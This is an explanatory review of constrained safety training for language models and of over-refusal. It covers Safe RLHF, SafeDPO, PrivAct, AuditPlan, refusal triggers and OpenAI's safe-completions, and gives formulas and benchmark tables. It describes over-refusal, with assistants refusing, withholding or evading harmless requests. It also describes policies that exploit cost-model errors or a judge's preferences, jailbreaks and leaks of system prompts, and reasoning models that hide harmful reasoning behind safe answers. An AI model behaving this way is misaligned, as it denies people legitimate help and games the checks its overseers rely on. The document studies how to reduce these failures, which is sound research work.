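Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF in 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first method to train a language model on human feedback under an explicit safety constraint. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

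Annotators were somewhat more consistent when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference. In quality checks, researchers accepted at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. A policy trained with PPO on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two policies differed in both labels and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate labels contributed.

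The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. For the cost model, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. Each also has a label $s$, which is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues describe these terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that has zero cost and lies on the border between safe and unsafe.

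In the clinic example, the message with the bank balance has a cost of 2, the careful message has a cost of −1, and the loss is 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the careful message now has a cost of +1 despite its safe label, and the loss rises to 1.38. If the model were trained only on rankings, both sets of costs would give the same loss, so a limit of zero would have no fixed meaning.

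The first cost model scored 95.6% of its test answers on the correct side of zero. The cost models for the next two rounds of training did so for only 84.5% and 85.9%.

### A weight that changes during training

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

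$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda J_C\Big]$$

At any given moment, the policy trains on a weighted sum with weight $\lambda$. Training then adjusts the multiplier according to how far the recent average cost is from the limit:

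$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

In the last two rounds, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. If the average cost is 2 points under the limit, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Dai and colleagues divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ shifts weight from helpfulness to harm without making the updates larger. At $\lambda = 1$ the two count equally, and at $\lambda = 3$ harm has three-quarters of the weight.

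The developer chooses the limit on average cost, and training finds the multiplier, which acts as the weight. In the clinic example, the multiplier would settle around 2/3, where the careful message and the leak earn the same reward. With a lower multiplier, the policy would leak more often, pushing the average cost above the limit and raising the multiplier again. With a higher one, the leaks would stop, the average cost would drop below the limit and the multiplier would fall.

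### Seven fixed weights and three rounds of training

To find out whether the changing weight helped, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. The policies trained with weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

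This is slightly surprising, because in theory the best policy under an average limit is also a best policy for some fixed weight, the value where the multiplier settles. Perhaps that weight lay between the ones tested. Changing the weight during training may also have helped, since the pressure towards harmlessness eases once the policy meets the limit. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that finding a good fixed weight by trial and error can take many training runs.

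In each of the main experiment's three rounds, the researchers collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the latest version. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

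Human judges' helpfulness rating of the final model rose by 364 Elo points, a gap that means winning about 89% of comparisons, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse. However, the researchers didn't train a fixed-weight policy for three rounds as a comparison, so much of the improvement may have come from the new data. They also took some of the evaluation prompts from the same attacks that supplied training prompts. The starting model, from 2023, gave harmful answers to half of the evaluation prompts, which left far more room for improvement than a current assistant would.

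### What an average hides

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still leak private data. Suppose it answers 100 requests. Ninety-nine answers have a cost of −1, and one, which sends a patient's whole file to a stranger, has a cost of +50. The average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. A stricter limit doesn't remove the problem. Dai and colleagues set the limit at −3 in their last two rounds, but 99 answers at −4 and one at +90 would average −3.06 and still meet it.

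#### A test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of averages, which is that a policy may meet the limit on a sample of prompts by luck. During training, they add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so a policy with more variable costs has to meet a stricter limit. They then test the finished policy on $m$ prompts that they held back, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

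$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\;t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the procedure returns no model, and the developer can go back to the previous one. The procedure is meant to keep the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit to at most $\delta$.

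With $\delta = 0.1$, the policy with one disastrous answer in 100 fails the test, because its bound is +0.17. If the developer tests 4,000 answers and 40 of them are equally disastrous, the bound is −0.39 and the policy passes. More data makes the estimate of the average more certain, but you still can't tell from the average that some answers are disastrous.

The bound also assumes that test averages follow a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for rare, severe harms. If 2% of a policy's answers have a cost of +50 and the rest have a cost of −1, its true average is +0.02, just over the limit. About 13% of the time, a test of 100 answers would contain none of the bad ones and the policy would pass, which is more often than the 10% the bound is meant to allow. Chittepu and colleagues mention another bound that doesn't need a normal distribution if the maximum and minimum costs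 are known. Both bounds assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

In their experiments, GPT-4 compared the answers that two versions of Llama 3.2 3B gave to 100 prompts. It judged the high-confidence version more harmless 46 times and the Safe RLHF version 29 times, with 25 ties. The high-confidence version also won on helpfulness, by 55 to 30. In 30 repeated runs with a smaller model, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. Thirty runs are barely enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

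#### Giving the worst cases more weight

To address rare harms, *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. The worst five of the 100 answers above have an average cost of 9.2, so by this measure the policy far exceeds a limit of zero.

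Zhang and colleagues apply such a measure at each token instead of once per answer. As the assistant writes to the stranger, the calculation includes how badly the rest of the message could turn out. They align the policy with helpfulness first and then with safety, and prove that under certain assumptions this produces the best policy for their objective. They report that the method preserves helpfulness and greatly reduces rare, severe harms. However, a kind of leak that never occurs in the training data can't affect the estimate of the worst cases.

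#### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit and colleagues keep the average but remove the changing multiplier. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R - \lambda\,\max(J_C,\,0)$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ stays fixed. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this gives no extra credit for being safer than the limit requires. In the clinic example, a refusal would gain nothing from its very low cost, so a high weight wouldn't make it beat the careful message.

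Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the violation small. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the best policy that obeys the limit, so its penalty can't be more than the helpfulness it gains by breaking the limit. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 200, the average cost can exceed the limit by at most 10/200, or 0.05. This bound applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. In practice, they use a moderate penalty that they don't derive from the theorem.

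They acknowledge that the method enforces safety on average, not for each answer. Their cost runs from 0 to 1, so a single leak can't have a cost of +50. But if the limit is 0.1 and 95 out of 100 answers cost 0.05, the other five could leak completely and the average would still be below the limit.

Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model about 60% of the time, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had also replaced the cost model, partly because of keyword errors in the original, so this result doesn't show how much the new penalty contributed.

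#### Excluding unsafe answers

SafeDPO (2025) sets a stricter target, a policy that never gives an unsafe answer. In effect, every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity. In the closed-form solution behind DPO, an answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so an unsafe answer has zero probability however helpful it is. When a preference pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, the safe one must therefore be preferred, even if annotators found the unsafe one more helpful.

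According to Zhang and colleagues, SafeDPO needs only small changes to DPO and one additional setting for safety. It trains in a single stage, so it has no multiplier to adjust. However, only the ideal solution gives unsafe responses zero probability. Like DPO, SafeDPO learns from a limited set of preference pairs, so it can miss a new kind of leak.

#### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | What it promises | Conditions, apart from a correct measure of harm |
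|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Training pushes the average cost towards the limit, with no guarantee for the finished policy | None, since it makes no guarantee |
| High-confidence constraints | With a chosen probability, a policy that passes the test has an average cost within the limit | Users send the same mix of prompts, and the statistical assumptions hold |
| Risk-aware stepwise alignment | The ideal policy meets a limit that emphasises the worst outcomes | Training reaches the ideal policy |
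| Fixed penalty | The ideal policy exceeds the average limit by no more than a chosen amount | The penalty is large enough and training reaches the ideal policy |
| SafeDPO | The ideal policy never gives an unsafe answer | Training reaches the ideal policy |

Every guarantee in the table applies only to answers that a cost model or a set of labels identifies as harmful. If the cost model gives a message containing the bank balance a score of −1, none of these methods will discourage it. A held-out test doesn't help if it uses the same cost model as training, because the policy may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

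Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee has another gap. They trained their cost model only on rankings, without the two terms that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. Their procedure can therefore show that the average cost is below zero, but nothing in the training makes zero the border between safe and unsafe answers.

Researchers also disagree about how to build the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs only on safe-or-unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues had used a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it improved harmlessness much less than a cost model trained on both labels and rankings. The two groups used different data, so each could be right about its own classifier.

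### PrivAct: no credit for helpful leaks

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, argue that a weighted sum teaches a policy to accept small leaks in return for large gains in helpfulness. They trained a system of three agents on cases from *PrivacyLens*. One agent drafts a message, another criticises the draft and the last writes the final version. The reward for the final message is

$$R = \begin{cases} -\min\big(L^{\alpha} + H^{\beta} + b_1,\; 1\big) & \text{if } L > 0\\[2pt] b_2 + (1-b_2)\,H^{\beta} & \text{if } L = 0\end{cases}$$

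$L$ is the share of the sensitive items that the message reveals, and $H$ is its helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model judges both. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 2 and $b_1$ is 0.

Any leak makes the reward negative. The exponent on $L$ increases the penalty for small leaks, so a useless message that reveals one of four sensitive items earns −0.5 instead of −0.25. Helpfulness increases the penalty further, and the same leak in a message rated "good" earns −0.94. This removes any incentive to leak for the sake of helpfulness, though the leak harms the person whose information is revealed no more when the message is useful.

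Each agent writes four versions of its output for every input, which produces 64 final messages per case. A criticism's reward is the average reward of the final messages that follow from it. Cheng and colleagues then label each agent's outputs as preferred if their reward is at least 0.5 and rejected otherwise, and train with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

Because of this sorting, the exact penalty for a leak has no effect on the pairs that train the last agent. A leaking message is always on the rejected side. The setting $b_2$ matters more, because it determines how helpful a message must be to count as preferred. The judge rates messages as excellent, good, unsatisfactory or poor. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the formula and the reported results give:

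| $b_2$ | Lowest rating that a preferred final message can have | Leakage rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not applicable | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 0 | Excellent | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5% | 0.64 |

With $b_2$ at 0, training made the system leak more often, even though the training never favoured a final message in which the judge had found a leak. Accepting only excellent messages probably encouraged more detailed ones, which contain more information that can leak. The gate prevents extra helpfulness from directly offsetting a leak, but the developer still has to weigh privacy against helpfulness when deciding how helpful a message must be.

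The headline result comes from Mistral 7B. Cheng and colleagues compared their system with the same three agents before training, with a prompt that asks for discretion, and with an existing design in which separate agents pick out private information and withhold it. They tested all of them on 99 cases that they had kept out of training, with ten messages per case:

| System | Leakage, judged by Mistral | Helpfulness, judged by Mistral | Leakage, judged by GPT-4o | Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4o |
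|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy measures | 20.0% | 0.84 | 28.8% | 0.71 |
| Privacy prompt | 17.3% | 0.83 | 28.3% | 0.69 |
| Agents that withhold private information | 23.7% | 0.87 | 37.3% | 0.78 |
| PrivAct, $b_2 = 0.3$ | 11.4% | 0.86 | 21.0% | 0.47 |
| PrivAct, $b_2 = 0.45$ | 9.4% | 0.83 | 17.5% | 0.62 |

The paper's summary gives a reduction in leakage of up to 12.32 percentage points, from 23.7% to 11.4%. The 23.7% comes from a system that leaked more than the one with no privacy measures. Compared with the latter, the reduction is 8.6 points.

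The results also depend heavily on the judge. Training raised helpfulness slightly when Mistral was the judge, but lowered it sharply, from 0.71 to 0.47, when GPT-4o was. Cheng and colleagues name no other judge for the training reward, so Mistral presumably supplied that too, and the policy may have learned to write what Mistral rates highly. In Shao and colleagues' earlier checks, Mistral's judgements matched people's well on leaks but only moderately on helpfulness.

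With GPT-4o as the judge, several other PrivAct systems leaked more than their untrained versions, including both Llama 8B and Qwen3-4B with $b_2$ at 0.3. Only a $b_2$ of 0.45 reduced leakage in all four models under both judges. The gate affects only what the policy learns, so it can't block leaks after training. In the trained Mistral system with $b_2$ at 0.45, the Mistral judge still found a leak in at least one of the ten messages for 41% of cases, down from 58% before training.

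Training did improve performance on one unfamiliar task. In *ConfAIde*, a separate privacy benchmark, a model summarises a meeting for someone who missed the first part. It must leave out what the others said about that person earlier but include public information such as deadlines. After training for the role of the last agent, all four models tested made fewer errors, though their error rates still ranged from 45% to 80%.

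### AuditPlan: a gate on the model's stated plan

A refusal can be correct for the wrong reason. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained models to write a short plan before each answer and made much of the reward depend on whether the plan was correct. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the model's safety training) or an attempt to make the model leak information, and states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. Users don't see the plan, but developers can check it.

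"Leakage" here means revealing the developer's hidden instructions or secret test strings, not personal data. The leak detector has three tiers:

1. A program looks for whole or partial copies of the secret test strings.
2. Pattern matching looks for phrases that often introduce a disclosure, such as "my system prompt".
3. A language model rates the risk of a leak from 0 to 10, to catch paraphrases.

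A developer could use the same design for personal data, with a patient's restricted items in the first tier and formats such as card numbers in the second. The third tier would need information about who will receive the message.

Jampani and colleagues compared their gate with a weighted sum of five scores for safety, absence of leaks, correctness of the plan, helpfulness and format. They object that a policy can collect part of the weighted sum through shortcuts, such as refusing too many requests or writing a convincing plan and ignoring it. In their constructed example, a student asks for a comparison of PPO and GRPO for an assignment, and the model labels the request a jailbreak and refuses. The refusal still earns credit for containing no leak and having the right format.

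Their gate first gives each response a base reward:

| Plan | Answer | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unreadable | Safe or unsafe | 0 |

They then add the same five scores, with weights, to the base reward. The method therefore combines a gate with a weighted sum, and an unsafe answer can still receive some credit. If the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer even gets a higher base reward than a safe one. Jampani and colleagues say they intended the opposite order, and the separate safety scores may restore it if their weights are large enough.

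They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with 300 prompts of each kind. The figures for the gate are averages over three training runs:

| Training reward | Successful jailbreaks | Leaks of protected text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no plan | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Answer with a free-form explanation | 18.9% | 0.88% | 9.8% |
| Plan, weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
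| Plan, gate | 11.6% | 0.36% | 2.0% |

The gate roughly halved the number of successful jailbreaks and greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. The evidence on leaks is much weaker, because only about three prompts out of 300 caused leaks with the weighted sum and about one with the gate. The table also has only one weighted-sum result, and other weights might have done better. Jampani and colleagues tried six variations of the gate's values. All six refused fewer harmless requests than the weighted sum, and five allowed fewer jailbreaks.

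Even with the gate, the model labelled the threat correctly only 72% of the time, up from 58% with the weighted sum. A correct label might be harder still to define for private data. The plan would have to identify which items the recipient should receive, and developers would need an agreed answer for every training example.

### One cost for toxicity and privacy, or one each

The Safe RLHF cost model uses a single number to cover 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech and privacy violations. This takes little extra work, but good performance on one kind of harm can hide poor performance on another. Suppose half of the training prompts are likely to elicit insults and the other half are likely to elicit private information. If the average cost is −3 on the first half and +2 on the second, the overall average is −0.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though it regularly leaks private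 information.

With separate costs, the policy in this example would fail the privacy limit. The objective would have two multipliers:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda_{\text{tox}}\,J_{\text{tox}} - \lambda_{\text{priv}}\,J_{\text{priv}}$$

With separate multipliers for privacy and toxicity, too many leaks would raise only the privacy multiplier. With a single shared multiplier, they would also make the policy more cautious about rude language, for example when a tenant needs to quote her landlord's insults. The constrained methods that Dai and colleagues built on already allow any number of constraints, each with its own limit.

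Separate costs also let each scorer use the information it needs. A shared cost model trained on short questions and answers, as in Safe RLHF, never learns to use a patient's file or the recipient's identity.

There is some evidence that a shared cost can reduce both kinds of harm. Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on prompts in eight categories, including insults and privacy. Both methods used the same cost model for all harms. GPT-4 rated their method at least as good as Safe RLHF in every category. But the comparison doesn't show whether separate costs would have worked better, because neither method used them, and each category had few prompts.

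Li and colleagues' experiment gives an indirect reason for scoring privacy and toxicity separately. Privacy leakage rose in their models while toxicity barely changed, so a developer who watched only a combined score might have missed the increase.

Training a separate cost model for each harm takes more labels, and each model has fewer relevant examples to learn from. The limits on toxicity and privacy leaks can also conflict, so that no useful policy satisfies both. With gates, each added check can reject more good answers. If a toxicity check and a privacy check each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, 19% of good answers earn no credit for helpfulness.

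## Over-refusal: what it is, why penalties cause it and what reduces it

Over-refusal means declining a request that would be harmless to answer, or needlessly withholding part of the answer. A policy trained with a penalty for toxic text or privacy leaks can learn to do this because a refusal almost always passes a safety check, whatever the request was.

### Refusing, withholding and evading

Suppose a volunteer who moderates a tenants' forum asks an assistant to mark which of 20 reported posts contain slurs. The assistant could refuse fully, saying that it can't engage with hateful content. It could help partially, labelling 15 mild posts but skipping the five worst, which she most wants to remove. Or it could evade the request by offering general advice about fair moderation and labelling nothing. All three responses leave the abuse on the forum for longer.

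Privacy penalties can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tenant asks the assistant to fill in a housing benefit form from her own records. The council needs her income and bank balance to decide the claim, so entering them respects her privacy. The assistant could refuse to handle financial data, give general instructions instead of filling in the form, or complete it but leave the bank balance blank. The last may be the worst outcome, because she might send the form without noticing the gap.

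A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would catch only the full refusals in these examples. A language model that grades helpfulness on a scale can also mark down the unlabelled posts and the blank field, if it can identify what a complete answer would contain.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two widely used tests of over-refusal consist mainly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of them, plus 200 similar prompts that a model should refuse, which reveal models that answer everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes OR-Bench, from 2024, as 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, with a separate set of toxic prompts and a harder subset that strong models still struggle with. That subset, OR-Bench-Hard, has about 1,000 prompts. On both tests, the usual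 score is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

Recent models do well on XSTest but much worse on OR-Bench-Hard. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-14B with different instructions and no extra training. The safety column is an average over five sets of harmful prompts.

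| Instructions to Qwen3-14B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety | 73.8% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 88.7% | 5.2% | 46.9% |
| Safety rules that the model can look up | 97.7% | 14.0% | 80.6% |

A single sentence tripled refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but a developer who checked only XSTest would have seen them rise by less than two points. Some of the OR-Bench refusals may be reasonable, because its prompts are generated automatically and can include some that a careful person would also decline.

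Both tests include privacy questions, so they measure one kind of privacy over-refusal. XSTest, for example, includes questions about public information and fictional characters. The prompts in both tests are short and come without a form or file, so they can show whether a model refuses to give out a public office's phone number, but not whether it leaves a bank balance off a form.

Some of the privacy tests described earlier come closer to measuring over-refusal. Ebead and colleagues counted how often a model refused to give information to its rightful recipient. The utility score that Lan and colleagues used falls whenever a message omits a required item, so it also detects partial withholding. The adjusted leakage rate corrects for refusals but doesn't count them.

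### Why refusing pays

Take the housing benefit form again. Suppose a completed form earns 1 point for helpfulness, a refusal earns nothing, and a scorer subtracts 5 points whenever it detects a leak. If the scorer wrongly flags one completed form in five, filling in the form earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 5, which is zero. With any more false alarms, the policy does better by refusing. In general, answering a harmless request pays only if

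$$\text{false-alarm rate} < \frac{\text{reward for helping}}{\text{penalty}}$$

A developer who doubles the penalty to stop rare leaks needs a scorer with half as many false alarms to keep the average penalty on harmless answers the same. A scorer that matches number formats could flag many completed forms, and one that matches offensive words could flag many of the moderator's labelled posts. Refusals rarely set off false alarms, partly because some guard models treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety.

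Even a small penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the assistant writes four versions of the form that would each get a reward of 1.5, but two lose 0.1 for a borderline phrase. The advantages are +1 for the unpenalised versions and −1 for the penalised ones, the same as if the penalty had been ten times larger.

Wang and colleagues saw a small penalty eliminate a behaviour in this way. They were training a model that could look up safety rules, and wanted it to do so only when it needed them. They subtracted 0.1 from its reward, which had a maximum of 1.5, whenever it looked up the rules for a harmless prompt. Within 50 training steps, it had stopped looking them up for harmless prompts altogether.

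### Refusal triggers

False alarms explain why a policy might refuse a particular harmless request during training, but not why it would go on to refuse maths problems. Xue and colleagues trace such refusals to harmless wording in the harmful training prompts, which they call refusal triggers. In one of their examples, training a model to refuse a request for help in making a fake testimonial video with paid actors also links refusal to "Can you help me" and to making a video.

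Researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and retrieve documents. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B that had already lost most of its tendency to refuse and fine-tuned it on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. The model refused 4% of the cleaned-up prompts before this training and 71% afterwards. The trained model refused only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped details such as the cabinet, so refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training prompts.

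A similar pattern appeared in the internal representations of another model, Llama 2. The harmless prompts it refused had representations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the prompts it answered did. This is a correlation, but it fits the paraphrase result.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues argue that general prompts are too different from the harmful ones to break the link between refusal triggers and refusal. They replaced about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 harmless examples based on the triggers, and tried this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with PPO using a rule-based reward.

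| Training of the Llama 3 model | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful SorryBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8% | 10% | 0% | 85.7% |
| SFT, general examples | 99.9% | 96% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| SFT, matched examples | 59.2% | 56% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| PPO, general examples | 98.5% | 67% | 0% | 8.2% |
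| PPO, matched examples | 57.1% | 18% | 0% | 25.3% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with about one-ninetieth of the data, but they also made the model less safe, especially under PPO, where it answered three times as many harmful prompts as it did with general examples. The model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, far more than before training.

No company would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems, so these figures exaggerate over-refusal in commercial systems, which are trained on a much broader mix of data. The refusal detector also looked for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would have counted an evasive reply to the moderator as an answer, as well as a safe but unusually worded response to a harmful prompt.

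The same remedy should work for privacy training. If a harmful prompt is a request to fill in a loan application with a neighbour's details, the matched example would be a request to fill in the same application with the user's own. The model then has to learn to respond according to whose details they are, because the rest of the wording no longer predicts the right response.

### Safe-completion training

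OpenAI used to train its models to judge whether a prompt was acceptable and then either comply in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much that decision can depend on phrasing. They asked o3, which was trained this way, for technical details about lighting fireworks from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in words that sounded more suspicious.

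For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent behind the request. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the written policy scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. Another reward model gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, and the reward is

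$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose a tenant wants her former landlord's home address so that she can send him legal papers. With invented scores, the reward might work out like this:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the address from a leaked database | 1 | 0 | 0 |
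| Names his street but not the house number | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Says only that it can't help | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Explains how to get an address for legal papers through official channels | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal receives a low reward even though it is perfectly safe, so training favours better responses. This works only if the helpfulness model scores good alternatives higher than a bare refusal.

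Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores leaves severe violations with little reward, but it still lets helpfulness make up for minor ones. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety earns 0.9, while one that scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.85. If the safety model treats one unnecessary personal detail as a minor violation, a policy could earn a higher reward by including it.

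Before this stage, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of direct answers, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and refusals with alternatives. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal if a user clearly says he wants to hurt someone, even when the information itself would be acceptable. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as the next step after the rule-based rewards the company developed for GPT-4.

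#### OpenAI's results

OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, including some about private or sensitive data, and generated four answers to each. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

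In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and unclear prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal. A bare refusal gets 1 on the rating scale, while a refusal with good alternatives can get 3, so much of the gain probably comes from better refusals of requests that should be refused. The smaller gains on harmless and unclear prompts are more relevant, as is a separate test on 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous. In that test, the experimental model's helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

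OpenAI also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic grades, but they don't cover privacy or toxic language.

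When safe-completion models did give unsafe answers, the harm was usually less serious. Among unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. Partial answers suit this kind of topic because a general explanation can be useful without the dangerous details. Personal data often can't be divided this way. A landlord's street without the house number may be useless for posting legal papers but still help someone who intends to wait outside his home.

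### Paying for answers to harmless prompts

Safe-completion training needs a detailed policy and two capable reward models. Several research groups have tried simpler rewards on small open models, often with a separate rule for prompts already labelled harmless.

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless. A program looks for standard refusal phrases, then adds points for refusing a harmful prompt and subtracts the same number for refusing a harmless one. The model also earns points for explaining its safety judgement in the required format. A helpfulness model then scores the answers to each harmless prompt, and those that score above the group's average earn extra points. If the assistant evades the moderator's request, it avoids the refusal penalty but will probably miss this bonus.

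Wang and colleagues developed adaptive safe context learning, which lets the model decide whether to look up written safety rules before it answers. There are 107 rules in 21 categories, including privacy. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1.5. A safe response to a harmless prompt earns 0.5, plus another 1 if it actually answers the prompt, so a refusal gives up two-thirds of the reward. Mistakes in using the lookup tool reduce the total.

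During training, the model looked up the rules more and more often. Wang and colleagues suspected that GRPO was reinforcing lookups simply because most sampled responses already included them. They therefore gave more weight to whichever choice was rarer in each group. If six of eight responses look up the rules, their advantages are multiplied by about 0.85 and those of the other two by about 1.46. This reduced lookups and improved scores on maths and science questions, but it didn't reduce over-refusal. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO with the same reward produced slightly fewer refusals on average (4.4%, compared with 6.0% with the reweighting). The reward was therefore mainly responsible for reducing refusals.

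Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, score the reasoning and the answer separately. They wanted to correct models that reason their way towards a harmful answer and then give a safe one. On a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

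where $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning and $k$ is the number before the first one that recognises the harm and turns towards refusing. If this happens after four sentences out of 20, the reasoning scores 0.9 and the answer scores 1, the reward is 0.86. If it never happens, the reward is at most 0.5. On a harmless prompt, the reward depends only on the answer, which another language model rates from 0 for full help to 10 for a complete refusal. A form with a blank field might get a 4 and earn 0.6, so this reward can discourage partial withholding.

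The table shows the main results before and after training, converted to percentages where higher is better. CoCoNot is another test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The safety tests differ between the three projects, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

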